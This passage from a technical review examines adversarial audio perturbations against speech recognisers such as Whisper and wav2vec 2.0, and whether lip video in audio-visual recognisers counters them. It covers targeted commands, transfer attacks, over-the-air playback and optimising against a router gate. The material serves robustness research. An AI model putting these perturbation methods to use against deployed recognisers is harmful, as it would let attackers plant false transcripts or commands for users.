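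The comparison with SpeechBrain shows that one model can be much more robust to noise than another but only slightly more robust to attack. The multilingual Whisper small is similar in size to the SpeechBrain model and about as accurate on clean speech. Its WER was 37 points lower in white noise, but under the untargeted attack the two were almost equal, at 61.5% and 63.2%. The English-only Whisper small beat SpeechBrain by 43 points in noise but by only about 9 under attack. With only 75 utterances, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

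Larger Whisper models did better both in noise and under attack, so the two kinds of robustness are somewhat related. But Whisper's lead over SpeechBrain in noise mostly disappeared under attack. A low WER in babble is therefore weak evidence that an audio-visual recogniser would resist an attack.

When Olivier and Raj limited the largest change to any one sample instead of the total energy, even fainter perturbations worked. These perturbations had roughly 1/80,000 of the energy of the speech (an average SNR of about 49 dB) and raised Whisper large's WER to 38.8%.

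The targeted attack produced the exact command for 9 to 14 of the 17 utterances on the multilingual Whisper models, 13 to 17 on the English-only ones, and all 17 on SpeechBrain. Whisper was somewhat harder to steer to a chosen sentence, especially in its multilingual versions, though 17 utterances are too few to rank the models reliably. The successful perturbations averaged 29.5 dB for Whisper medium and 26.6 dB for Whisper large. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that only attacks above 30 dB count as successes, so the success rates for these two models may include larger perturbations than the rule allows.

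An attacker can cause transcription errors by targeting an earlier step. Multilingual Whisper detects the language before it transcribes, and Olivier and Raj used perturbations at 45 dB to make Whisper medium detect the wrong one. Its WER then rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian speech. A fused recogniser might have similar weak points in the steps before transcription.

### Noise and attack under the same limit

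Olivier and Raj compared loud noise with faint perturbations. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) instead held noise and attack to the same limit. Using 1,000 LibriSpeech utterances, they capped the change to each sample of the waveform and compared random changes within that cap with optimized ones.

| Cap on each sample's change (full scale = 1) | Whisper base, random noise: WER (%) | Whisper base, optimized: WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0 base, random noise: WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0 base, optimized: WER (%) |
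|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.25 | 5.25 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 0.001 | 5.21 | 38.46 | 3.89 | 10.06 |
| 0.005 | 5.51 | 76.78 | 4.02 | 17.38 |
| 0.02 | 6.14 | 95.52 | 5.23 | 34.12 |

Random noise hardly affected either recognizer. At the 0.001 cap, an optimized perturbation raised Whisper's WER from about 5% to 38%. Optimized values can be at the cap more often than random ones, so the perturbation may have up to three times the energy of random noise with the same cap. The extra energy can't explain the result, because random noise at the 0.005 cap, with 25 times the energy of random noise at 0.001, left Whisper's WER at 5.5%.

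The damage varied greatly between the two recognisers. Wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before it is fine-tuned on transcripts, had a WER of only 10% at the 0.001 cap. Some of the gap could be due to how well the optimization worked on each model.

### Close to the original is not the same as inaudible

These results all suggest that a recording can have a very high SNR and still produce a bad transcript. At 40 dB, an attack leaves many errors for lip reading to correct, while noise leaves almost none.

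A high SNR doesn't guarantee that a listener will miss the change, because hearing also depends on a sound's timing and pitch. A loud tone can hide a fainter one of nearby pitch, an effect called masking. Some attackers therefore limit how loud the perturbation can be at each pitch and moment. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* combines this kind of limit with a cap on the perturbation's total energy in attacks on systems that clean up noisy speech.

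Prescott and colleagues estimated sound quality with PESQ, a computed score that was 4.64 for an unchanged recording in their test. At the 0.001 cap, the attacked Whisper recordings scored 4.12 and the noisy ones 4.30, so both were close to the original. At the 0.02 cap, the attack raised Whisper's WER to 96% but lowered PESQ to 1.59, so it would be obvious to most listeners.

Listening tests give better evidence. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten volunteers compared attacked recordings with the originals and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard attacked recordings alone, they found no significant distortion in 92%. Their transcripts of the attacked speech had a word error rate of 5.5%, compared with 75.4% for Whisper small. Since the words were still clear to people, a video of the speaker would still match what a listener heard.

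These perturbations have no fixed SNR. Liao and colleagues changed a network's internal description of the speech, then rebuilt the whole recording with a vocoder, a network that turns such descriptions into sound. A rebuilt recording can sound almost the same as the original even if many samples differ, so the perturbation may be hard to notice despite a low SNR. A faint hiss, by contrast, can be easy to hear in a silent pause even when the SNR is high.

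### Attacks that carry over to other recognisers

Olivier and Raj's main attacks required the parameters of the model under attack. Recent work shows that a related public model is often enough.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on private recognisers that organizations make by fine-tuning a public model on their own data. The attacker optimizes a perturbation on the public model, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and never queries the private one. Across four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), these perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights and evidently leaves much of that model's vulnerability in place.

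Training models on a mixture of clean and attacked speech, partly using perturbations optimized on the public model, cut the average word error rate (WER) under attack to 27.8%, while the clean WER rose to 18.9%. The protection was weaker when the attacker used the same procedure to train a stand-in for the private model. In tests on three of the recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, WER under that attack was 37 to 49%.

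Several audio-visual recognisers, including Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR, are built on Whisper's public audio encoder. An attacker might therefore be able to optimize a perturbation on Whisper and use it against one of them. The results on fine-tuned models make this plausible but don't establish it, because an audio-visual recogniser adds video, fusion and sometimes a new decoder.

Perturbations transfer less reliably between unrelated recognisers. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a network to generate perturbations at 20 dB SNR against wav2vec 2.0. In the most damaging condition, wav2vec 2.0's WER rose from 2.05% to 35.6%, whereas white noise at the same SNR changed it by no more than 0.2 points. The same perturbations raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar recogniser, to 19%, but Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean WER of 4%. Xie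 and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override damaged sound, and that Whisper's different audio input and training also help.

Changing the internal description of speech seems to make an attack transfer more easily to other models. Liao and colleagues optimized only against Whisper small, but their recordings also raised WER to 53.0% on Whisper large, 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks they tested transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Training Whisper small on attacked speech worked well against waveform perturbations, cutting WER under a standard gradient attack from 61.1% to 8.7%, but the new attack still produced a WER of 71.3%.

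One possible reason is that different recognisers learn similar representations of speech sounds, even if they respond differently to individual samples. If so, a perturbation that alters those representations could also affect the audio encoder of an audio-visual recogniser. Whether the transcript changes would depend on how much the lip video influences the decoder.

### From audio files to real rooms

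In most of these experiments, researchers edit a recording and feed the file directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Many also assume white-box access and enough time to prepare the attack. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, notes that most attack methods need a perturbation tailored to each recording. Exceptions include a single short sound that makes Whisper end its transcript early.

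A live attacker also has to act before hearing the words. Xie and colleagues' system listens to the start of an utterance, uses a language model to predict what comes next and generates a perturbation for the next three seconds. This takes 0.6 seconds on average, but the 35.6% figure is for an attack with no delay. With a half-second delay and the same amount of prior speech, WER was 16.3%. The test was also digital, so it didn't include the effects of a room.

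Their results also show how an attack test can understate a recogniser's vulnerability. For comparison, they ran a standard gradient attack that had the complete recording and the true transcript. It reached only 17.0% WER in the condition where their own system reached 35.6% under the same SNR limit, so it missed more harmful perturbations. The WER measured under any one attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case WER. A recogniser with video that seems robust may only have been tested with an attack that was poorly optimized for it.

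Playing a perturbation through the air adds echoes, background sound and distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried a targeted attack with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop microphone. He optimized the perturbation over more than 700 simulated rooms and penalized any part of it that masking would not hide. He played each attack ten times and got the exact target sentence at most four times, or never when he left out the simulated rooms. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

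Liao and colleagues had more success with an untargeted attack. They played 100 utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on smartphones. WER was 7.5% for the original speech and 78.2% for the attacked speech. They recorded indoors at a fixed playback volume and regard the test as preliminary. An untargeted attack is also easier than the one Protopopov attempted, so the two results don't conflict.

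How well the digital results apply to audio-visual recognition depends on how the attacker has access to the audio. An attacker who uploads a prepared video controls the audio file exactly and can take as long as needed, so digital tests represent that case well. An attacker in the room with a live speaker would have to predict the speech, play the perturbation aloud and allow for the room's effect on it.

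## Whether the recogniser turns to the lips when the sound misleads it

Noise makes the words in a recording harder to identify, while an attack pushes the recogniser towards different words. The lips match the true words in both cases, but they can correct an attacked transcript only if the recogniser gives them more weight than the misleading sound. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from noise tests and from clips in which clear sound and lips disagree.

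### The argument for protection

There is a natural argument that lip reading should protect a recogniser against an audio-only attack:

1. The attacker changes only the sound, so the video still shows what the speaker said.
2. The lips carry enough information to correct the errors that the attack causes.
3. The fused decoder gives the lips more weight when the sound is unreliable.
4. The attacker therefore has to overcome the lips as well, which takes a larger perturbation.

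The argument is most convincing for a targeted attack. Suppose a speaker says "bring the mat in from the porch" and the attacker wants the transcript to read "leave the door unlocked tonight". The speaker's lips close four times, for the "b" in "bring", the "m" in "mat", the "m" in "from" and the "p" in "porch". Nothing in the attacker's sentence requires closed lips. Changing the sound doesn't remove these closures from the video, so an ideal recogniser would conclude that the sound and the lips cannot belong to the same utterance.

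Noise tests with a competing voice also offer some support, because that voice, like an attack, gives the recogniser strong evidence for the wrong words. Adding video to AV-HuBERT cut the word error rate (WER) in these tests by more than 90% at 0 dB. But the audio still contained the true voice, so the recogniser could use lip movements to pick it out. In attacked audio, the recogniser's audio features may no longer represent the true words, even though a listener can still hear them.

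An untargeted attack is harder to resist than a targeted one because any wrong word counts as a success. If the attacker turns "mat" into "bat", lip reading hardly helps because the two words look almost the same on the lips.

### Adding evidence from sound and lips

A small calculation shows which step of the argument matters most. Suppose the recogniser has to choose between "mat" and "rat", which are equally likely beforehand. If the sound a and the video v are independent once the word is known, their evidence adds up as log-odds:

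log [P(mat | a, v) / P(rat | a, v)] = log [P(a | mat) / P(a | rat)] + log [P(v | mat) / P(v | rat)].

A positive total favours "mat". In this invented example, clean sound contributes +4, or odds of about 55 to 1, and the lips contribute +1, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

| Condition | Evidence from sound | Evidence from lips | Total | Probability of "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sound | +4 | +1 | +5 | 99% |
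| Heavy noise | 0 | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| Attack towards "rat" | −4 | +1 | −3 | 5% |
| Attack towards "bat" | −4 | 0 | −4 | 2% |

Heavy noise removes the evidence in the sound, so the recogniser relies on the lips and picks the right word. The attack puts false evidence in the sound. The lips are as informative as before, but the combined evidence totals −3, so the recogniser picks the wrong word.

The attacker has to lower the evidence from the sound by just over 4 without video and just over 5 with it. If the shift grows in proportion to the perturbation's amplitude, the attacker needs 25% more amplitude (1.9 dB) with video. For "bat", the lips add nothing, so the attacker needs a reduction of just over 4 either way.

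In noise, the recogniser could simply add the evidence from the two streams without changing how it weighed them, but under attack this fails. Suppose the decoder multiplied the evidence from the sound by a weight w. The total for "mat" against "rat" would be 1 − 4w, so the true word would win only if w fell below a quarter. If the attacker drove the evidence from the sound to −8, w would have to fall below an eighth. No weight would let "mat" beat "bat", because there is no visual evidence to distinguish them.

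A recogniser can benefit from lip reading in noise without relying more on the lips when the sound misleads it. Real recognisers also do not simply add independent evidence from the sound and the lips. A trained network might learn to discount sound that contradicts the lips, or bad sound might distort how it uses the lips.

### Whether the video stays untouched inside the model

An audio-only attack leaves the video file intact by definition. Inside the model, the visual features stay intact only until they meet the audio.

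AV-HuBERT joins the audio and video streams before its main encoder, so attacked sound can affect the lip features in every later layer. In *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) measured how far the streams mix. They trained a small classifier on the internal features of AV-HuBERT Base to identify which of 14 classes of mouth shape the speaker was making. With features from the last layer, the classifier was 69% accurate when the model received only video, 85% when it also received sound with babble at −5 dB, and 93% when the added sound was clean.

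Even the model's representation of the mouth shape therefore depends partly on the sound. Papadopoulos and Harte did not test attacked audio, but a perturbation could plausibly distort these shared features and weaken the visual evidence as well as the audio evidence.

Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo encode the video separately, so an attack on the audio doesn't change their visual features before fusion. In Whisper-Flamingo, though, the decoder's state determines which moments of the video it uses, and that state depends on the audio and the words already transcribed. An attack might therefore direct it to the wrong moments even though every visual feature is correct.

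### How much the lips can correct

On LRS3, the lips seem to carry plenty of information. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte found that three leading models had word error rates of 19 to 29% from the lips alone, so an attack that pushed the error rate well above 30% would leave many errors that lip reading could correct. Lip-only error rates are much higher on other recordings.

| Test speech | Auto-AVSR: lip-only WER (%) | AV-HuBERT: lip-only WER (%) | Llama-AVSR: lip-only WER (%) |
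|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 talks | 19.1 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| Read sentences, professional lipspeakers | 25.9 | 38.7 | 43.9 |
| Read sentences, volunteers | 45.6 | 63.7 | 88.0 |
| GRID commands | 66.5 | 83.8 | 116.4 |
| Commands spoken while hearing noise, front view | 64.9 | 87.1 | 111.0 |
| Commands spoken while hearing noise, side view | 92.5 | 102.5 | 180.6 |

There were only three lipspeakers (people trained to articulate clearly for deaf and hard-of-hearing audiences), all women, but the gap between them and the volunteers is large. Turning the camera by 30 degrees made little difference in the read sentences, but a full side view made lip reading nearly useless.

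Some of the success on LRS3 also comes from knowledge of English rather than lip movements. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) tested lip-reading models on 2,189 isolated words, which give a model no sentence context. The best model, a version of Auto-AVSR, had a WER of 65%. Human participants did worse, at 83%.

The researchers also built a predictor that used no video. They gave it the first three speech sounds of each word, and it guessed the rest from patterns in LRS3's training text. It identified 41% of the isolated words, compared with 35% for the best lip-reading model, and 77% of the words in the LRS3 test set. The comparison somewhat favours the predictor, because it received its three sounds without error. But it shows that a little phonetic information can be enough to identify many words when the vocabulary is familiar. The models' errors also correlated more strongly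 with how rare a word was in the training text (0.35 on average) than with how hard it was for people to lip-read (0.22).

A fused decoder already uses knowledge of English alongside the sound, so a lip-only WER overstates what the video adds to it. But the decoder may only need the video to help it choose between two or three candidate words, which is much easier than identifying a word from scratch, so the video could still help even if the lip-only WER is high.

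Lip movements can't help the recogniser choose between words that look alike. When Papadopoulos and Harte plotted AV-HuBERT's internal features for video alone, "f" and "v" formed one broad cluster. With clean sound, the cluster split into one group for each. The model evidently tells the two apart mostly from the audio, which the attacker controls.

### How the balance shifts in noise

*Dr. SHAP-AV* provides the most detailed evidence on how much fused models rely on sound and on lips. Cappellazzo and colleagues studied six trained recognisers: AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo, Llama-AVSR, Omni-AVSR and Llama-SMoP, a variant of Llama-AVSR that passes both streams through a shared set of small expert networks. They tested all six on LRS3 and four on LRS2, with clean speech and with added noise from 10 dB down to −10 dB.

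The first test used clean speech and removed either the video or the audio. Every model's WER stayed close to normal without video, but for most models it rose by a factor of ten to a hundred without audio. Clean sound is therefore nearly sufficient on its own, but removing a whole stream can't show how much the models rely on each one when both are present.

For that, Cappellazzo and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the audio and visual features, and the result is the log-probability that the model gives to each piece of text it writes. The researchers add the features one at a time in a random order, with the missing ones set to zero, and record how much each addition changes the log-probability. The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect over all orders:

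φᵢ = average of [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S is the set of features already in place and f(S) is the log-probability with only those features available.

In a made-up case with one audio feature and one visual feature, the log-probability is −3 with neither, −1 with only the audio, −2 with only the video and −0.5 with both. The audio adds 2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. The video adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.75. The two values add up to the full rise of 2.5, and the audio's share is 70%.

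Real clips have far too many features to try every order, so the researchers sampled 2,000 combinations. A second way of sampling gave similar results. They then defined the audio contribution as

A-SHAP = Σ|φ| over audio features / Σ|φ| over all features.

On LRS3, the audio contribution was 63 to 73% for most models in clean speech and 38 to 46% at −10 dB. Most models thus rely more on the lips as noise increases, but audio still contributes around two fifths of the total at −10 dB, where the speech has a tenth of the energy of the noise. Whisper-Flamingo's audio contribution fell from 66% at 0 dB to 40% at −10 dB, while Auto-AVSR's stayed near 57% throughout. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this stability to Auto-AVSR's fusion network, which applies the same learned weights whatever the quality of the input.

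The results on LRS2 were similar except for Whisper-Flamingo:

| Model | Clean: audio contribution (%) | 10 dB (%) | 0 dB (%) | −5 dB (%) | −10 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

Whisper-Flamingo's video encoder had been fine-tuned on LRS3, and the researchers think it was poorly suited to the BBC clips in LRS2. If so, the balance between sound and lips depends on how well the video matches the training data as well as on the architecture.

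Cappellazzo and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on the lips when they transcribe a clip poorly. They grouped clips by word error rate within each noise level and found almost no difference between the groups. For Omni-AVSR, the audio contribution across groups was 45 to 46% at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −10 dB and 60 to 65% at 2.5 dB. For Whisper-Flamingo, the corresponding ranges were 38 to 45% and 67 to 70%. SNR shifted the balance between audio and video by up to 27 points, while recognition difficulty usually shifted it by only 3 to 7, in no consistent direction.

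### What this implies for attacked sound

An attacked clip has a high SNR but is transcribed wrongly. If the recogniser's balance between audio and video depends on SNR and not on whether the transcript is going wrong, it may not shift to the lips at all on such a clip. On LRS2, noise at 10 dB SNR lowered the audio contribution by less than one point, and a perturbation at 40 dB SNR has a thousandth of that noise's energy.

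This inference is untested, because Cappellazzo and colleagues used no adversarial inputs. It is also doubtful, because none of the six models measures SNR directly. Each responds to its internal features, which an attack can change drastically while hardly changing the waveform. At the same SNR, music and environmental noise shifted the balance less than babble did. They also caused far fewer recognition errors, with WERs of 2.6 to 7.8% at −10 dB, compared with 26.3 to 40.9% for babble. The shift may therefore depend on how badly the noise disrupts the speech features and not just on its energy.

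An untargeted attack might disrupt the features much as loud noise does, and the model might then rely more on the lips. A successful targeted attack is less likely to have this effect, because it has to produce features that make the decoder output a fluent sentence. Measuring Shapley values on attacked clips would help settle this.

Such a measurement would need care, however, because A-SHAP ignores the direction of each contribution. The earlier example shows the difficulty if its evidence from sound comes from two audio features:

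| Condition | Audio feature 1 | Audio feature 2 | Lips | Total for "mat" | Audio contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sound | +2 | +2 | +1 | +5 | 80% |
| Heavy noise | +2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | 80% |
| Attack towards "rat" | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 | 80% |

The audio contribution is 80% in all three rows, although the sound leads the recogniser to the right answer in the first, has effects that cancel out in the second and misleads the recogniser in the third. This may also help explain how Auto-AVSR can benefit from lip reading in noise while its audio contribution stays flat. To see whether lip reading was counteracting an attack, researchers would have to keep the sign of each contribution and calculate the contributions to the true words as well as to the words the model produced.

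The method has other limits. Setting features to zero gives the models inputs unlike those they trained on, and four of the six fail almost completely without audio. The researchers acknowledge that zeros may not exactly match missing information, but argue that the comparison holds because they masked every model the same way. They also took babble from one collection for four of the models and from another for AV-HuBERT and Whisper-Flamingo, so small differences between the two groups may not be meaningful.

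*Dr. SHAP-AV* also found that features from each moment of a clip, in both sound and video, contribute mostly to the words spoken around that moment. This pattern weakens but survives at −10 dB. Lip movements that contradict a false word therefore count mostly at that word's place in the transcript. Less helpfully, Whisper-Flamingo and Omni-AVSR rely more on sound as the transcript gets longer. In the 20 longest clips, with clean sound, the audio contribution rose from 65% to 71% for Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% for Omni-AVSR. In noise, it dipped in the middle and then climbed. *Dr. SHAP-AV* suggests that the words already transcribed help the model to interpret the noisy sound. If an attack corrupts the early words, the same process could contribute to further errors. AV-HuBERT's balance between sound and video stayed almost constant.

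### Why training favours sound

The bias towards sound begins in training, because sound is easier to learn from. Once the recogniser predicts the transcript well from sound, little error remains to train the visual encoder.

In the log-odds example, if p is the probability of the true word, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the visual evidence has size 1 − p. With clean sound, the total of +5 gives a slope of size 0.007. In heavy noise, the total of +1 gives 0.27, about forty times as large. The visual encoder therefore learns most when the sound leaves the word in doubt, which fits the finding that noisy training makes video more useful.

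Developers can also strengthen the bias by accident. Video frames often go missing because of network delays or because the speaker turns away, so developers randomly remove frames during training to prepare the recogniser. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five Mandarin recognisers with removal rates from 0 to 70%. Models trained with more missing frames coped better when most or all of the video was missing. But they made more errors when the video was complete, and their transcripts and internal features became more like those of an audio-only recogniser.

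Dai and colleagues call this an excessive bias towards audio. They did not test attacks, but the bias suggests a trade-off for security, because preparing a model for bad video may make it more likely to follow bad sound. They also cite earlier work in which removing audio during training reduced the bias.

Lin and Harte found signs of the same bias in errors on individual words. If a recogniser uses the lips, it should make fewer errors on words that people find easy to lip-read. AVEC showed a weak tendency to do so in pink noise at −5 and 0 dB, but the correlations between a word's visibility on the lips and AVEC's errors were only about −0.15, so visibility explains little of the variation. Auto-AVSR showed no significant relationship at any of three noise levels. Lin and Harte suggest that AVEC learned more from the video because it has additional training objectives inside its encoders,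 before the audio and video streams are combined.

A test with the camera at the speaker's side supports the same conclusion. On Jain and Harte's recordings of commands, made while the speakers heard noise, moving from a front view to a side view raised Auto-AVSR's lip-only WER by 28 points but its audio-visual WER only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The recorded audio was clean, and the model evidently relied on it. That is desirable when the video is poor, but under an audio-only attack the model would be relying on the input that the attacker had changed.

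### When clear sound and lips disagree

Among experiments that don't use adversarial audio, those on the McGurk effect most closely resemble an attack. In this illusion, a person who hears "ba" while watching someone say "ga" often reports hearing "da". The sound is clean and audible, as in a typical attack, but it conflicts with the lip movements.

Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, tested several networks on nine such pairings of real words. One pairing combined the sound of "mat" with the lip movements for "dead", which can fuse into "gnat". For each clip, they checked whether the network's internal features were closest to those for the word in the audio, the word on the lips or the fused word.

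The networks included AV-HuBERT, an older recogniser called Deep AVSR and a small network that the researchers built. In every comparison, training with noise increased the share of clips that matched the lips or the fused word. This is encouraging for protection against adversarial audio, because it means that noisy training can give the lips more influence even when the test sound is clean and the SNR is high.

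Grasse and Tata trained their small network at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 dB down to −15 dB. The influence of the lips grew as the ratio fell to −5 dB, but at −10 and −15 dB the network followed the sound on every conflicting clip. It still identified at least 95% of words correctly when sound and lips agreed, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the change. Grasse and Tata could not explain the reversal.

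*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) tested AV-HuBERT on 25 clips that paired the sound of "ba" with the lips of "ga". The model output "da" for 17 clips and "ba" for the other 8, but never "ga", the syllable on the lips. Its confidence in "da" was about as high as its confidence in correct answers on matched clips. This is a small, single-author study of one pair of syllables, so these proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

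The two experiments suggest that lips can change the recogniser's answer without determining it. In an attack where the sound points to the attacker's word and the lips to the true one, the recogniser may write a third word. A targeted attack would then fail, because it needs the exact sentence, but an untargeted attack would still succeed. The high confidence that Portillo López observed also means that the model's certainty might not reveal the conflict.

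Neither experiment used adversarial sound. The recordings of "ba" and "mat" were ordinary speech, which can support the wrong answer only so strongly. An attacker can keep optimising a perturbation, within its size limit, until the evidence from the sound outweighs the evidence from the lips. Grasse and Tata also classified internal features rather than producing transcripts.

AV-HuBERT's pre-training included some conflicts between sound and video. Stretches of video were replaced with video from other clips, and the model had to identify the replacements. But the false input was always the video, so the model could have learned to detect a mismatch without learning to rely less on the sound.

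### Weighting the lips by estimated reliability

Some newer designs estimate how reliable the sound is and adjust the influence of the lips accordingly. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition via Router-Gated Cross-Modal Feature Fusion*, added a separate network, which they call a router, to AV-HuBERT. They adapted it from a method for detecting deepfake videos. The router does not measure noise. It predicts from the sound what the features of the video should be, then compares the prediction with the real ones:

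s = cos(v, v̂),

where v stands for the real video features, v̂ for the prediction from the sound, and cos for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A low score means that the sound and the lips do not fit together. The score then sets a gate,

λ = tanh(1 − s),

which controls how much extra visual information enters each layer of the decoder:

new state = old state + g × λ × (visual information),

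where g is a strength that each layer learns in training. A score of 0.9 gives a gate of 0.10, a score of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a score of 0 gives 0.76.

Lim and colleagues tested the design with babble, music and natural sounds at 0, 5 and 10 dB. The average score fell steadily as the noise grew. On LRS3, the router and gates cut the average WER from 13.4% to 7.7% for models fine-tuned on clean speech and from 8.6% to 7.2% for models fine-tuned with noise. They also reduced Whisper-Flamingo's average WER from 4.5% to 3.9%.

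Better weighting accounts for only part of these gains. In a smaller experiment, the full design lowered the average WER from 7.8% to 6.7%. Adding ordinary layers without gates lowered it to 7.2%, which is about half of that improvement. The WER also fell in clean speech, where the gate should help least.

Lim and colleagues did not test the router on adversarial audio. In principle, its score should detect an attack better than a measure of noise would, because even a faint perturbation can make the sound disagree with the lips. Whether the score would fall depends on how the perturbation affects the router itself.

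Suppose the attacker optimizes a perturbation against AV-HuBERT alone, turning "mat" into "rat". The perturbation may have little effect on the router's own audio encoder, which Lim and colleagues trained separately, though partly on the same LRS3 talks that AV-HuBERT learned from. The router would then still predict closed lips from the sound, and the real lips would match. The score would stay high, so the gate would admit little extra visual information. The opposite happens in loud noise, because the noise damages the input to both networks.

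If the perturbation does carry over, the router might predict the open mouth of "rat" while the video shows closed lips. The score would then fall and the gate would open, as the argument for protection requires. If the router predicted the mouth shape of "bat" instead, it would almost match the video, so the score would hardly change. The router might also miss brief conflicts, because it samples only 16 frames from each 3.2-second clip, or one every 0.2 seconds, and lips often close for less time than that.

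Even an open gate may not be enough, because the formula adds visual information to the decoder's state without removing the audio information already there. In the log-odds example, the gate would have to multiply the +1 from the lips by more than four to outweigh the unchanged −4 from the sound.

An attacker with white-box access can also optimise against the router. Cosine similarity and tanh both have usable gradients, so the attacker can compute how each audio sample affects the gate as well as the transcript. The attacker could look for a perturbation that produces the wrong words and keeps the score high. If the router and the recogniser process sound in similar ways, these goals conflict for "rat", because sound that fits closed lips is poor evidence for that word. They conflict less if the two networks respond to different details of the waveform, and hardly at all for "bat", which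 also starts with closed lips.

### How much the attacker has to overcome

The lips can force an attacker to use a larger perturbation without making the attack impractical. In the log-odds example, an attacker who had been working at 40 dB would need about 38 dB instead, and few listeners would notice the difference. At 20 dB, where the perturbation might become audible, its amplitude would be ten times larger than at 40 dB. To force the attacker to that level, the lips would have to contribute +36, nine times as much as the clean sound, assuming the two contributions simply add.

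How much harder the video makes the attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the recogniser to output a chosen sentence has to overcome every visible conflict between the mouth shapes that sentence requires and those in the video. An attacker who only wants errors can leave the most visible words alone and change the others. A white-box attack tends to do this automatically, because it uses gradients to find the changes in the sound that most increase the loss when the model also receives the real video of the speaker's lips.

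## Attacks on audio-visual speech recognisers

Researchers have attacked AVSR models, but in the best-documented experiment the attacker could alter the video of the lips as well as the audio. Its results give some indirect evidence about whether unaltered video would help against adversarial audio. A limited search that named AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR found no audio-only attack on any of them.

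### Attacking sound and lips together

The experiment comes from Ma, Petridis and Pantic's *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2021, first released in 2019). They attacked two AVSR models, with full access to each, to produce clips for testing a detector that checks how well the sound and the lips are synchronised. One model was trained on LRW, a collection of short BBC clips covering 500 words, and picks a single word for each clip. The other was trained on GRID's six-word commands and transcribes whole sentences.

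On LRW, the model recognised 97.20% of the unaltered words. An iterative gradient attack on both streams lowered its accuracy to between 0 and 0.07%, according to the results table. The paper's prose gives 7%, apparently by mistake. Random guessing among 500 words would be right 0.2% of the time, so the attack reliably pushed the model away from the correct word rather than only removing useful information.

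This shows that an AVSR model can fail almost completely under attack. But the attacker had changed the pixels showing the mouth, so the model had no trustworthy input left.

For GRID, Ma and colleagues adapted a harder, targeted attack from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). Carlini and Wagner had used their attack on DeepSpeech, an audio-only recogniser. It could produce phrases unrelated to the original, whereas Houdini, the best targeted attack before it, could only produce similar-sounding ones.

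With two streams, the attacker's problem is, in outline, to

minimize L(f(a + δₐ, v + δᵥ), y′) subject to max|δₐ| ≤ εₐ and max|δᵥ| ≤ εᵥ,

where a is the sound, v the video and y′ the sentence the attacker has chosen. The limit εₐ caps the change to any audio sample, and εᵥ caps the change to any pixel. An audio-only attack is the case where εᵥ is zero.

Ma and colleagues tried several combinations of limits. The table gives the share of attacks that produced exactly the chosen sentence.

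| Audio limit | Success with video limit 8 (%) | Success with video limit 4 (%) | Fall (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 77 | 66 | 11 | 14% |
| 512 | 36 | 19 | 17 | 47% |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 75% |

Halving the permitted change to the video made the attack less successful at every audio limit. The relative drop in success was largest at the tightest audio limit. With a generous audio limit, the attacker had little need for the extra change to the video.

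### How much the video limit mattered

By a rough estimate from the table, an attacker could also offset the tighter video limit by raising the audio limit about 2 dB. At an audio limit of 512, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with the looser video limit and 19% with the tighter one. With the tighter video limit, success rose to 66% at an audio limit of 1024. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts the audio limit needed to get back to 36% at about 660, an increase of 2.2 dB. The same calculation for the 8% success rate gives 2.1 dB.

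Halving the video limit put the attacker at a small disadvantage of about 2 dB, an estimate interpolated from a handful of success rates.

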